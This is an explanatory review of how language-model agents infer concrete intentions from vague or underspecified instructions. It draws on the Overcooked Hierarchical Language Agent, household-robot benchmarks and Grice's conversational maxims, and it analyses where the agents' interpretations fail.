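# How language models infer a concrete intention from a vague instruction, and where the inference goes wrong

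## What a vague instruction leaves out and what can fill the gap

People giving instructions usually leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out. They do the same with large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models now also edit files, send messages and run software for people. A model that acts on a vague instruction has to settle on one specific goal, which may be the wrong one.

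Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, paired a human with an AI player in the cooking game Overcooked, where two players share a kitchen and must serve soups before each order's deadline. The human could give commands in ordinary language. In their example, the human says "Chop 3 tomatoes", the AI player chops them and reports back, and the human then says "one more". The second command names no ingredient and no action, so only a cook who had heard the first would know to chop a fourth tomato.

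The instruction is what the person says or types, here "one more". The intention is the specific outcome the person wants, including its limits. In this case, the person wants one more chopped tomato and nothing done to the lettuce. The inferred intention is the specific goal the model settles on, which may differ from the intention. The agent that Liu and colleagues built infers the intention in a separate stage. An instruction is underspecified if, even with the available context, it does not determine a single intended course of action. "One more" is not underspecified in this kitchen because the earlier command makes its meaning clear. It would be underspecified if it were the first thing said in the game.

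### Ambiguous words and underspecified instructions

Ambiguity is different, though people confuse the two in everyday speech. An ambiguous word or sentence has several meanings in the language itself, as "bat" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with a speaker who has three sisters and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". That phrase has a single meaning but leaves open which sister the speaker will visit.

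She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply the distinction to software agents. They call a request underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine the intended sequence of actions, so the same request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. For example, an order for filet mignon (another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked. A diner who gets it raw will complain that this isn't what they meant, but a customer at the butcher's won't.

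An ambiguous word can be harmless when the context settles its meaning, as when someone in a baseball dugout asks for a bat. But an agent can understand a word perfectly well and still not know what to do. She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do, and nothing in the context favours any of these.

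The problem arose in programs long before language models. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, moved blocks around a simulated table and used the preceding dialogue to work out which cone a user meant by "the cone". But in the sample dialogue in *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU*, when the user typed "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids in view, the program replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant and did nothing.

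Whether missing information makes an instruction underspecified also depends partly on who is reading. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by deleting pieces of information from well-specified office tasks and running agents on what was left. In 15 of the 233 altered tasks the deletion was "benign", meaning that the agents reliably supplied the missing piece and every trial ended in the same successful state. In 146 every trial failed, in 54 the outcome varied from trial to trial, and in the remaining 18 the deletion had produced a new task that made sense on its own. These figures are a poor guide to how often everyday omissions are harmless, because the procedure favoured deleting information that looked both critical and hard to guess.

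Vague wording and missing information may also affect agents differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an ambiguous version and a missing-information version of the same tasks. For example, where the full instruction asks for a precise line count of a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the missing-information version names the file without saying what to produce. Agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues, however, observed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while leaving the information out gave them a chance to notice the gap. The two results can be reconciled because nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' runs, so an agent that noticed the gap gained nothing by asking.

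### What people leave out

The most familiar thing a vague instruction leaves out is which object the speaker means. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person tidying a room who says to a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" There may be several things on the sofa, but if the person has just been putting books into a box, "that" is most likely another book.

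People leave out quantities too. "Chop some tomatoes" gives no number, though in Overcooked the open orders and their recipes may supply one. Sometimes the missing quantity is a threshold. Pu and colleagues give the example "list top customers", which doesn't specify how many customers to list or whether to rank them by revenue or number of purchases.

An instruction can also leave out the action itself. Liu and colleagues collected another remark from players, "the soup order is about to timeout". Grammatically it is a statement, but they treat it as a hint that means "cook the soup". That reading depends on the state of the kitchen, because if the soup is already done, the useful response is to plate and serve it.

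Gaps in scope are harder to notice. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, study the maintenance work that programmers hand to agents, such as deleting stale branches (separate lines of work within a software project). Such an instruction can leave open which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, and how broad or destructive the operation may be. "Stale" could mean a month without changes or a year, and it may be unclear whether the agent should include a colleague's branches or may force the deletion of unmerged work. Two people can agree on the action and still disagree about its scope, and a wrong guess can destroy things that nobody can restore.

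Missing limits are also easy to overlook because the sentence seems complete without them. Pu and colleagues cut "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users, which left "Find me all users". This is a clear instruction for a different task, so an agent has no particular reason to suspect that something is missing.

A vague instruction may also leave out when to stop. An agent told to "fix the failing tests in auth.ts" can stop when the tests pass, but "improve this codebase" has no clear endpoint. The AI company Anthropic uses the second phrase in its developer documentation as an example of an open-ended prompt on which an agent can run for a long time, and recommends setting a budget. A spending cap ends the work, but it doesn't show whether the person would have been satisfied earlier.

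Some of these gaps cause much more trouble than others, at least in programming. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer gave only a problem statement, or one with a little extra such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the problems in two standard coding benchmarks were that sparse. A typical request is something like "this crashes on empty input, fix it", which leaves open whether the program should return an empty result, show an error message or do something else.

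Kim and colleagues then varied what the request contained while keeping the task the same. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the rate of successful fixes by about 8 percentage points. For new features, stating the motivation raised the success rate by up to 7 points. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer set-up made no measurable difference, perhaps because an agent can often reproduce a crash by running the code, whereas the desired behaviour may be known only to the developer. Only about 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the motivation.

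### Why people leave it out

Leaving things out is usually good communication. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that conversation is usually cooperative and proposed a Cooperative Principle, roughly that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* includes two rules about quantity under this principle, which are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. The player who says "one more" is following the second rule. Listeners use the same principle to infer more than a remark literally says. If a cooperating teammate mentions that a soup order is running out of time, the remark must be relevant to what the two of them are doing, and the obvious interpretation is that somebody should see to the soup.

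Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, describe the underlying trade-off between clarity and ease. A clear signal lets the listener recover the meaning with high probability, while an easy one is quick to produce and process. Only a limited number of words are short and common, so perfect clarity takes effort. Pilots make that effort when they say "Bravo" for B over a noisy radio, and people avoid it when they use a pronoun.

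Their argument has a mathematical core. The listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning *M* is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

If "one more" could equally well refer to a tomato to chop, a lettuce to chop, a soup to cook or a plate to serve, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its meaning. If the earlier command raises the tomato's probability to 90% and the other three meanings split the rest equally, the uncertainty falls to about 0.63 bits. In general, if the context *C* carries any information about the meaning *M*, then on average H(M|C) < H(M). Words only have to supply the information that the context does not, so an efficient language will look ambiguous out of context.

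The proof assumes that speaker and listener have similar expectations about the world and the same ability to use the context. Two people who have worked in the same kitchen for an hour come close to meeting this assumption. It is the proof's weak point when applied to language models, because a person typing to a model may be relying on things the model has never had access to, such as a conversation in the corridor or a team's habit of keeping old branches for audits.

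Some omissions aren't efficient. Huang and colleagues point out that users may lack the time or the knowledge to specify everything. Someone who doesn't know that a limit needs stating hasn't decided that the listener can infer it. Grice's rules help a listener recover what a speaker left out on purpose, but they help much less with what the speaker never thought of.

### What a model has to go on

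A model can draw on four kinds of evidence. The command history is the person's earlier instructions, or a record of how the model interpreted them, and it shows that "one more" means one more tomato. The action history is what the person or the agent has already done, such as putting books into the box. The environment state is the facts about the world that the model can see, such as open orders, objects in a room or files on a disk. Small details can matter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the example of a file called test_utils.py, whose likely purpose depends on whether it is in a folder of tests or among the core program files.

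The fourth kind is general knowledge of what people want, which lets the robot guess that somebody who is tidying up will want similar things together. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models use such knowledge to meet requirements they aren't given. They collected 60 requirements that people might plausibly have for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left different ones out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on formatting requirements (70.7%) and much worse on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. They were also less consistent across prompts on unstated requirements than on stated ones. The models are old now, the newest being OpenAI's o3-mini, and the percentages will have changed.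 The pattern is what one would expect, because general knowledge covers what most people want most of the time but includes little about a particular person or an unusual case.

A language model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It reads the request, runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and repeats until it produces a reply with no tool call. Beyond its training, it has only its context to go on, which is the text the model receives at each step. The context holds the person's messages, the agent's past actions and the contents of files in one sequence. If it grows too long, the software may replace its older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens.

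Let *u* be the utterance, or instruction as given; *h* the history of commands and actions; *s* the state of the environment; and *g* the person's intended goal. The model receives *u* and as much of *h* and *s* as its context holds, but never *g*. General knowledge has no symbol because it is already in the model, where it makes some goals more likely than others before any instruction is given. Wan and colleagues divide the person's intention more finely. The person has an overall goal, such as organizing the bedroom, picks one part of it to get help with, such as having all the books in the box, and then has a task in mind for the robot, such as handing over a particular book. Here *g* is the robot's task. The overall goal and the chosen part are also hidden, but a model that can infer them from *h* is much more likely to find *g*. An instruction is underspecified when *u*, *h* and *s*,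 combined with the model's general knowledge of people, still leave more than one *g* that the person could reasonably have meant.

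## How the Hierarchical Language Agent turns "one more" into a command

Liu and colleagues released their cooking-game agent, the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), in December 2023 and presented it the following year at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. HLA runs on GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2. Both models are very old by now, but the design is still useful to study because its intention stage has its own prompt and output. When HLA misreads a player, we can see the misreading and follow it through the rest of the system.

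### Two models and a script

Liu and colleagues divided the agent up to make it faster. Players in Overcooked make about three moves a second, and a call to a large model took seconds. In their version of the game, a round lasts 100 seconds and most orders expire after 60. There are four soups, each with a person's name, such as Bob Soup, which needs lettuce and tomato, and David Soup, which needs lettuce, tomato and onion. A finished soup left in the pot for 25 seconds burns and sets the pot on fire, so an agent that waits for a large model before every move is likely to let soups burn.

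HLA uses GPT-3.5 for the slow work of interpreting the player's messages, replying to them and judging whether the agent has done what the player asked. A smaller model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, picks the next action from a list of 21, such as "Chop Tomato" or "Serve Bob Soup". Ordinary code then carries out the action. For "Chop Tomato", it finds a path to the tomatoes, takes one to a free chopping board, chops it and leaves it on a counter. When Liu and colleagues removed this code and had the smaller model choose among left, right, up and down, the agent got stuck beside the tomatoes.

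### From a message to one short command

When the player says "one more" after the three chopped tomatoes, the large model receives a prompt with the rules and recipes, instructions for interpreting messages, the open soup orders, the player's last intention (described as already satisfied) and the new message. It has to rewrite the message in a simpler form for a second model that has no access to the message history.

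The instructions divide messages into six types:

| Type of message | Example | Output the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | "Never mind" | "None" |
| Short-term request | "Chop 4 more" | Chop the vegetable from the last intention 4 times |
| Hint | "The David Soup is about to timeout!" | "Serve David Soup once" |
| Long-term request | "Keep chopping tomatoes" | Always keep chopping tomatoes |
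| Question | "What is Alice Soup?" | The same question, word for word |
| Special case | "Tell me the orders" | "What are the orders now?" |

"One more" is a short-term request. The last intention supplies both the action and the vegetable, so the output should be something like "Chop Tomato once". The prompt makes this fairly easy because it includes a worked example, "Chop 4 more", that is nearly the same sentence. GPT-3.5's success here is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle an ellipsis that nobody had anticipated.

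The intention stage receives the instruction *u*, a single line of the history *h* and, from the environment state *s*, only the list of orders. It outputs one guess at the goal *g*. The large model isn't given the contents of the pots and counters until later, when it checks progress. This doesn't matter for "one more", but it matters for hints. The prompt treats a warning that a soup is about to time out as a request to serve it, but the intention stage doesn't have the information to tell whether there is a finished soup to serve. In practice the small model has to handle this. Its own prompt lists the steps that must come before serving, and it can only choose actions that are possible at that moment.

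Under the prompt, the large model must follow the player even if the player asks for a soup that isn't on the orders. It can't add explanations or comments, and it has no output for "unclear". So if two readings are almost equally plausible, it still has to output one, and the small model receives that reading in the same form as an unambiguous one.

### Acting before the interpretation is ready

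In Liu and colleagues' latency test, the large model took 0.74 seconds on average to infer the intention, and the small model took another second to choose an action. Running them one after the other would have taken about 1.7 seconds. HLA sends the player's raw message to both models at once, which cut the average time to the first action to 1.07 seconds. The small model starts with the raw message, and the inferred intention replaces that message in the small model's prompt once the large model has produced it.

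When people played with HLA, the small model's immediate action usually matched the action that the inferred intention later led to (88% of the time in practice rounds and 84% in scored rounds). These figures only show that two parts of the agent agreed, and the player may have meant something else. Where the two differed, the immediate action may even have been the better one. The figures also don't capture mistakes about quantity, because "chop one" and "chop three" begin with the same action.

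Acting early does little harm in this kitchen, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and perhaps an onion. It would be a bad idea for an agent told to clean up old branches, because a wrong guess could delete work that someone still needs.

The small model doesn't have complete control over the next action either. HLA combines its preference with a score for how useful each action is in the game:

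log U(a|s) ∝ log P(a|s) + αV(a|s)

*a* is an action and *s* is the current state of the game. *P* is the probability that the small model assigns to the action, and *V* is a value that Liu and colleagues set by hand. HLA takes the action with the highest *U*. Chopping a vegetable is worth 0.5 if an order needs it and 0 if none does. Serving a soup that is on order is worth between 0.58 and 1, depending on how little time is left. Putting out a fire is worth 0.6. The weight *α* is small while a command is outstanding and larger once the agent has completed it.

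Some made-up probabilities show what *α* does. The player has asked for one more tomato, which no order needs, while a plated Bob Soup is waiting to be served. The small model gives chopping a probability of 0.6 and serving 0.1, and serving has a value of 0.58. With *α* = 1, chopping scores log 0.6 = −0.51 and serving scores log 0.1 + 0.58 = −1.72, so the agent chops. With *α* = 5, serving rises to 0.60 and the agent serves the soup. The weight controls how far the game's score can override what the player said. If a vague message leaves the small model's probabilities close together, even a small *α* lets the hand-set values determine the action.

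### Checking whether the command is finished

Because *α* changes when a command is complete, the large model periodically checks whether the agent has fulfilled the request. It receives the inferred intention, the orders with their remaining time, the items in the kitchen and a list of what the agent has done since the player's message arrived. It summarizes the actions that helped with the request, writes a short message to the player, and then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, HLA clears the intention and goes back to earning points.

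Without this check, an agent can get stuck on an old command. Liu and colleagues tested a version with only the small model, which treated a command as finished once its list of actions reached nine. At the start of a game, they asked it for Bob Soup, which was on order only once. After the soup had been served, the agent was still trying to cook it and telling the player that it was almost ready.

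The check tests only whether the agent has done enough. The prompt includes the line "It is OK if you've done more than he asks" and lets the large model ignore actions unrelated to the request. An agent that chopped five tomatoes in response to "one more" would pass, as would one that also chopped all the lettuce. An intention also includes limits, and nothing in HLA tests whether the agent stays within them. This seems a reasonable simplification in a game that lasts 100 seconds.

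A more serious weakness is that the check compares the agent's actions with the inferred intention, not with the player's words. If the large model misinterprets the message, the agent will pass the check by completing the wrong task.

### Thirty commands

Liu and colleagues tested the agent with 30 commands, ten in each of three classes. The first class specified quantities, as in "Help me cut 2 tomatoes". The second consisted mostly of hints, such as "The green cabbage looks perfect!", which was supposed to get the player some lettuce. The third contained references that Liu and colleagues call ambiguous, though most of these commands have only one sensible reading in context. The agent had five attempts at each command and passed if at least three succeeded within 60 seconds.

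| Version of the agent | Quantities | Hints | Ambiguous references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HLA | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| No intention stage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Intention stage merged with completion check | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large model without the small one | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Small model alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) replacing GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

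A separate intention stage ought to help most with ambiguous references, but the agent passed seven of those ten commands with the stage and six without it. If the ten commands were a random sample of such references, seven passes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Over all 30 commands the gap is wider, at 26 passes against 22, and the full agent was also quicker. Liu and colleagues counted every failure as 60 seconds, so we can work out how long each version took on the commands it passed. For ambiguous references, this was about 14 seconds with the intention stage and 27 without it. I put more weight on the difference in time than on the one extra pass.

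More surprisingly, the merged version did worse than the version with no intention stage. It used a single GPT-3.5 call to infer the intention, write to the player and judge completion. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did each job worse when it had several at once, and the longer output also took more time. If they are right, the benefit came from giving the inference its own call. A current model might do all three jobs well in one call.

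The large model without the small one, but with the intention stage, passed seven ambiguous references, as many as the full agent, though it needed about 31 seconds for the ones it passed. The small model alone passed three. Replacing GPT-3.5 in the full agent with the larger version of Llama 2 lowered the score to four, while shrinking the small model from 13 to 7 billion parameters left it at seven. These results suggest that the agent relied on the large model to understand the references and on the small one mostly for speed.

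Only six of the ten ambiguous references depend on an earlier command, as when "Chop 3 Tomatoes" comes before "One more please". The other four, such as "Cook the second order now!", depend on the list of orders. HLA failed three of the ten, including at least two of the six that depend on an earlier command, so it passed at most four of those six.

Except in those last four commands, Liu and colleagues also made sure that no open order called for the vegetable or soup the player wanted. This sensibly kept the agent from passing by doing what it would have done anyway, but it made some of the hints false. The agent received the message "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" when there was no order for Bob Soup. A human teammate might well have asked what the player was talking about. To pass, HLA had to rely on the player's words over the environment state, as its prompt instructed.

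### Playing with people

Liu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 15 for each of four kitchen layouts. After some practice, each volunteer played one scored round with the full HLA, one with the large model alone and one with the small model alone. Averaged over the four kitchens, HLA scored 116 points, the small model 81 and the large model 69.

These scores measure speed at least as much as understanding. The large model on its own had the intention stage and had matched HLA on ambiguous references, yet it came last in every kitchen. In the scored rounds it took 6.9 seconds on average to respond, against 3.0 for the small model and 1.0 for HLA. The ranking is the same by score as by speed. Some players hardly tested the agent's understanding, and at least one said nothing for the entire round.

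Players also preferred the small model to the large one for the accuracy of what it told them, and their comments mainly attributed this to the large model's delays. A correct statement about the kitchen may no longer be correct seven seconds later.

### Where the failed commands went wrong

HLA failed four of the 30 commands, and the large model made an error in all four. It labeled "Why are we always short of tomatoes?" as "None", meaning that the player wanted nothing. Two other types in the prompt fitted better. As a hint, the sentence means that somebody should chop tomatoes. As a question, it should have been passed on word for word, and the player would have received an answer but no tomatoes. The six types work well only if each message belongs to just one of them, but people often phrase requests as questions. The large model also output "None" when a player who had asked for two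 Cathy Soups followed up with "Can you do it again?" HLA did pass another command phrased as a question, "Can't you see the lettuce, uh?"

In another case the player said "Cook david soup once" and then "Help me with that again". The large model output "Cook Bob Soup once and Cook Alice Soup once". Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The model may have taken "that" to mean the open orders, which by design didn't include David Soup. The prompt also contains an example in which the player offers to cook the first order and asks the agent to "take charge of the rest". The output in that example also has two soups joined by "and".

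Whatever caused the error, no later part of HLA could catch it. The small model received a clear command to cook two soups in place of the player's latest message, and it had no record of the earlier ones. The completion check would report success once the agent had cooked Bob Soup and Alice Soup. If the player then said "again", the large model would start from the wrong two soups. Only the player, who was busy cooking, could notice the error, by reading the agent's chat messages or seeing the wrong vegetables on the chopping board.

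Liu and colleagues also supplied the correct intentions by hand to see whether the small model would have coped. It did in most cases, but with the Cathy Soups it wasted time on unnecessary actions and missed the deadline, which made one failure among the three ambiguous references. (Their appendix table lists this 33% failure rate under hints, but only one hint failed, so the two columns appear to be swapped.)

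I doubt it would have helped much in 2023 to give the small model the player's original message and earlier commands to compare with the inferred intention. The version with only the small model had the command history and still handled just three of ten ambiguous references correctly. A short, explicit command made the weak model usable. There is less reason to hide the history from a better second model.

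Another remedy is to let the player check the interpretation first. *Adaptive Command* (2025) describes a system for the strategy game StarCraft II in which a language model interprets the player's spoken instruction and suggests a change of tactics, which takes effect only if the player approves it. This check would have caught the David Soup error before anyone acted on it, but approving every "one more" in a kitchen would take longer than chopping the tomato.

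### What stronger models changed

Liu and colleagues suggested replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to improve the reading of hints. Stronger models followed, but later research on Overcooked mostly dropped the commands. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent using GPT-4o directly with HLA in three of the same kitchens. It allowed no communication, so the agent had to infer its partner's intention from behaviour alone. With human partners following a fixed strategy, the agent scored 121 against HLA's 99 in one kitchen, 101 against 60 in another and 104 against 87 in the third. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) likewise had people and agents settle on one of three recipes without explicit communication. None of these results shows how a newer model would do on the 30 commands, and GPT-3.5's particular misreadings are poor evidence about models released three years later.

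The later work shows that better reasoning made the speed problem worse. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models in a harder, real-time version of Overcooked. On their own, models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but rarely did anything useful, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were too slow. All of them did worse than a simple hand-written program.

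They replaced HLA's small model with such a program. It keeps the agent working while the language model reasons, and the language model updates the program's rules as needed. The slowest models improved the most. Paired with scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting went from −43 points in a standard loop of reasoning and acting to 55 in the new design. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, rose only from 36 to 40.

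The trade-off remained in late 2026. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested GPT-6.1-sol on six types of game, including Tetris and Snake. When the games paused for each response, it beat a much faster model called Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5, because GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond and Jev took half a second. Models also struggle without time pressure. In *DuoCook* (2026), an Overcooked-like test that pauses while the model thinks, five models that take images as input completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders.

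One way researchers have tried to avoid the delay is to have the model do its reasoning in advance. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write if-then rules for playing Overcooked, test them with a partner and revise the ones that failed. The finished rules run without the model, which cut the delay during play by 97%. But they can only cover situations that came up while they were being written and tested, so this approach doesn't suit a player who may say anything.

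Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, ran two models side by side, as in HLA, but let the fast one read the slow one's reasoning before it was finished. As they tightened the time limit in three games, one of them Overcooked, the slow model's score when run alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best score. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. HLA's trouble came from how little the large model passed to the small one, and this design passes more. If the large model's reasoning had gone back and forth between David Soup and the open orders, the small model could have read that as well as the conclusion.

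The division into two models may be temporary. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single small model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned, and fed it new observations in the middle of its reasoning. It did much better than Wen and colleagues' two-model design built on the same small model. Such an agent could presumably take in a teammate's correction the same way, but these games have no teammates, so the experiments didn't test this.

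## Evidence from earlier dialogue and from the person's own actions

The cooking agent's intention stage received only one line of history, the player's last request. In a home, the word that shows what "it" means may have come up several turns earlier, in a conversation about something else. Sometimes nobody has said that word, because the person's actions make the meaning obvious. Researchers have tested both kinds of evidence on simulated household robots.

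### Finding "it" in an earlier conversation

*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested whether language models can plan for a home robot when the person says "it" or "the heavy stuff" to mean the pot. The researchers kept only simulated household tasks, such as putting a heated potato in the sink, that a small language model could complete from a plain instruction. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote a conversation to precede each instruction and replaced some object names with vaguer phrases.

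Vagueness has three levels. At the explicit level, both the conversation and the instruction name the object. At the mixed level, only the conversation names it. At the implicit level, only the first mention in the conversation names it. For example, the person mentions a baked potato once, calls it "it" from then on, and finally says "put a heated one in the sink". Each level has three kinds of conversation: one that is complete, one that adds distracting names, such as a friend called Mug Star, and one that adds the names and also cuts some of the useful phrases.

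The table shows how often Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed the task after a full conversation. The model used SayCan, a method in which it picks each step from a list of the robot's skills.

| Wording | Instruction and conversation | Instruction only | Instruction rewritten first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 46.9% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| Mixed | 30.1% | 13.1% | 33.6% |
| Implicit | 22.1% | 9.4% | 29.3% |

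Vague wording lowered the success rate of all the planners that Jiang and colleagues tested by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points. The conversation helped Llama a great deal when the instruction was vague, but hurt its performance when the instruction was already clear. The distracting names changed Llama's success rate by less than two points at each level.

Most of the drop in performance came from picking the wrong object. GPT-4o-mini missed the right object in 7.1% of tasks with explicit wording and 46.2% with implicit wording. Failures in carrying out the plan became less common, but this doesn't mean that the planning improved, because these failures are counted only when the planner has found the right object, and it did so less often.

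The test itself may account for some of the drop. GPT-4o-mini's vaguer phrases are sometimes unlike anything a person would say. It changed a request to carry the purple pillow while turning on the lamp to "transport the lavender cushion while illuminating the light fixture". It also changed a request to examine a credit card by the light of a tall lamp into a request to look underneath the lamp for a misplaced card. Because that is a different task, a robot that did it properly could well fail the test.

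### Rewriting the instruction before planning

The last column of the table shows the results of a simple remedy. Jiang and colleagues first had the model read the conversation and output only a clear version of the instruction, such as "put a heated potato in the sink". A second call to the same model then planned from that version. This raised Llama's success rate by 6.5 points, averaged over all nine combinations of wording and conversation. Planning took only slightly longer, at about 0.6 seconds per step instead of 0.47.

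Telling the model to work out the references and plan in a single call barely helped with vague instructions, though it nearly doubled the length of the prompt. The cooking agent also did better with a separate intention stage than with one merged with other tasks. Jiang and colleagues think that small models focus too much on planning and stop using their ability to work out references. Their evidence is that the planner could often identify the object when prompted to think about what the phrase meant.

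However, the average gain is a poor measure of how well rewriting resolves vague references. Rewriting raised scores by about 10 points with explicit wording, where there was nothing to resolve, but by only 3 with mixed wording and 7 with implicit wording. With explicit wording, it brought Llama's score almost exactly to what it was without any conversation, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the conversation out of the planner's prompt. Rewriting also helped with references, but Llama still missed the object in 40.1% of implicit tasks, down from 53.9%.

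Whether rewriting helps also depends on the model that does it. Rewriting lowered the success rate of DeepSeekMath-7B, which was trained for mathematics and follows other instructions poorly. When a rewrite names the wrong object, the planner can't detect the mistake, just as the cooking agent's small model couldn't detect the David Soup error.

Nearly all of these models are small, because Jiang and colleagues wanted models that could run on a robot. The small models' success rates are weak evidence of how the large models of late 2026 would perform, since those can easily handle a conversation of a few turns.

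### Instructions given while the robot is working

People also give a robot instructions while it is doing a task. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, collected 484 instructions to a simulated household robot, many of them given mid-task. The software paused after every action so that the person could let the robot continue or type something else.

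In one exchange, the person asks the robot to move an egg to the countertop. The robot picks up the egg and goes to the countertop, and the person says "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1, which interpreted the instructions during data collection, correctly took "it" to mean the egg from the earlier dialogue. But its plan got the state of the environment wrong, because the first step was to pick up the egg, which the robot was already holding.

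Stoyanchev and colleagues then tested OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The prompt listed the objects under discussion, the objects in view, what the robot was holding and which steps of its last plan had succeeded. It also contained ten earlier instructions with their correct interpretations, chosen for their similarity to the current situation.

| When the person spoke | Instructions | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
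|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with the robot idle | 74 | 58% | 62% |
| After the robot had finished a plan | 246 | 74% | 71% |
| After the final step of a plan had failed | 37 | 78% | 60% |
| Before the first step of a new plan | 50 | 68% | 42% |
| Mid-plan, after a successful step | 39 | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-plan, after a failed step | 38 | 42% | 30% |

Instructions given in the middle of a plan were the hardest for both models, partly because they often leave out what should happen to the rest of the original plan. If a robot is making coffee and the person notices that the cup is dirty, "wash it first" means that the robot should wash the cup and then carry on making the coffee. A robot can interpret every word correctly and still make the mistake of stopping after it washes the cup.

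Stoyanchev and colleagues made this easier by letting the model output a short code for "continue the old plan", which ordinary software expanded into the remaining steps. Without the code, the models had to copy out the old plan themselves, and accuracy on interruptions after a successful step fell from 50% to 24% for gpt-5-mini and from 50% to 21% for Qwen3-4B.

The choice of examples also mattered. With five similar examples, gpt-5-mini interpreted 67% of all the instructions correctly, compared with 66% with forty random examples from the same type of context. A short record of how the robot handled similar situations seems to be more useful than a longer, unselected one.

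The percentages understate how well the models understood people, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference plan exactly, down to which of two potatoes the robot picked up. Even with the correct answer among the examples in its prompt, gpt-5-mini scored only 88%. The comparison between contexts is also a little unfair, because annotators checked all the instructions that followed a successful or failed step mid-plan, while GPT-4.1 wrote most of the other reference plans, which the person typing had accepted. There were fewer than 40 instructions after successful steps and fewer than 40 after failed ones, so a score of 50% in either group could easily be 15 points too high or too low. All the instructions came from four of the researchers, who knew how the robot worked.

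### What the person was doing before speaking

Sometimes there is no earlier dialogue to draw on, as when the person putting books in a box asks for "that from the sofa". *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a benchmark built around requests like this. A simulated person works toward a goal that the robot isn't told, stops partway and asks for something. The robot receives, as text, a list of the person's actions, the request and a description of a room with more than 200 movable objects.

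The requests are sorted into four levels according to what it takes to understand them. *A(u)* is the set of all concrete tasks that fit the words, *A(G)* the set that would help with the person's overall goal *G*, and *A(m)* the set that fits the meaning the person has in mind. *A(r)* is the set that fits the most likely meaning once the listener also considers why the person chose those words.

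| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | The person asks for the book on the sofa, and there is one book there |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | "That from the sofa" could be a book, a cushion or a hat, but only a book belongs in the box |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | A book and a coat on the sofa would both help, and the wording favours the book |
| 4 | A(m) ⊂ A(r) | Any fruit would complete the picnic, but the person wants an apple |

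At level 3, suppose there are books all over the room but only one coat. A person who wanted the coat could have just asked for it. The words "from the sofa" are useful only for telling one book from another, so the person probably wants the book. The listener here is applying Grice's rule that speakers should be no more informative than necessary. At level 4, the instruction is underspecified even for a listener who reasons this way.

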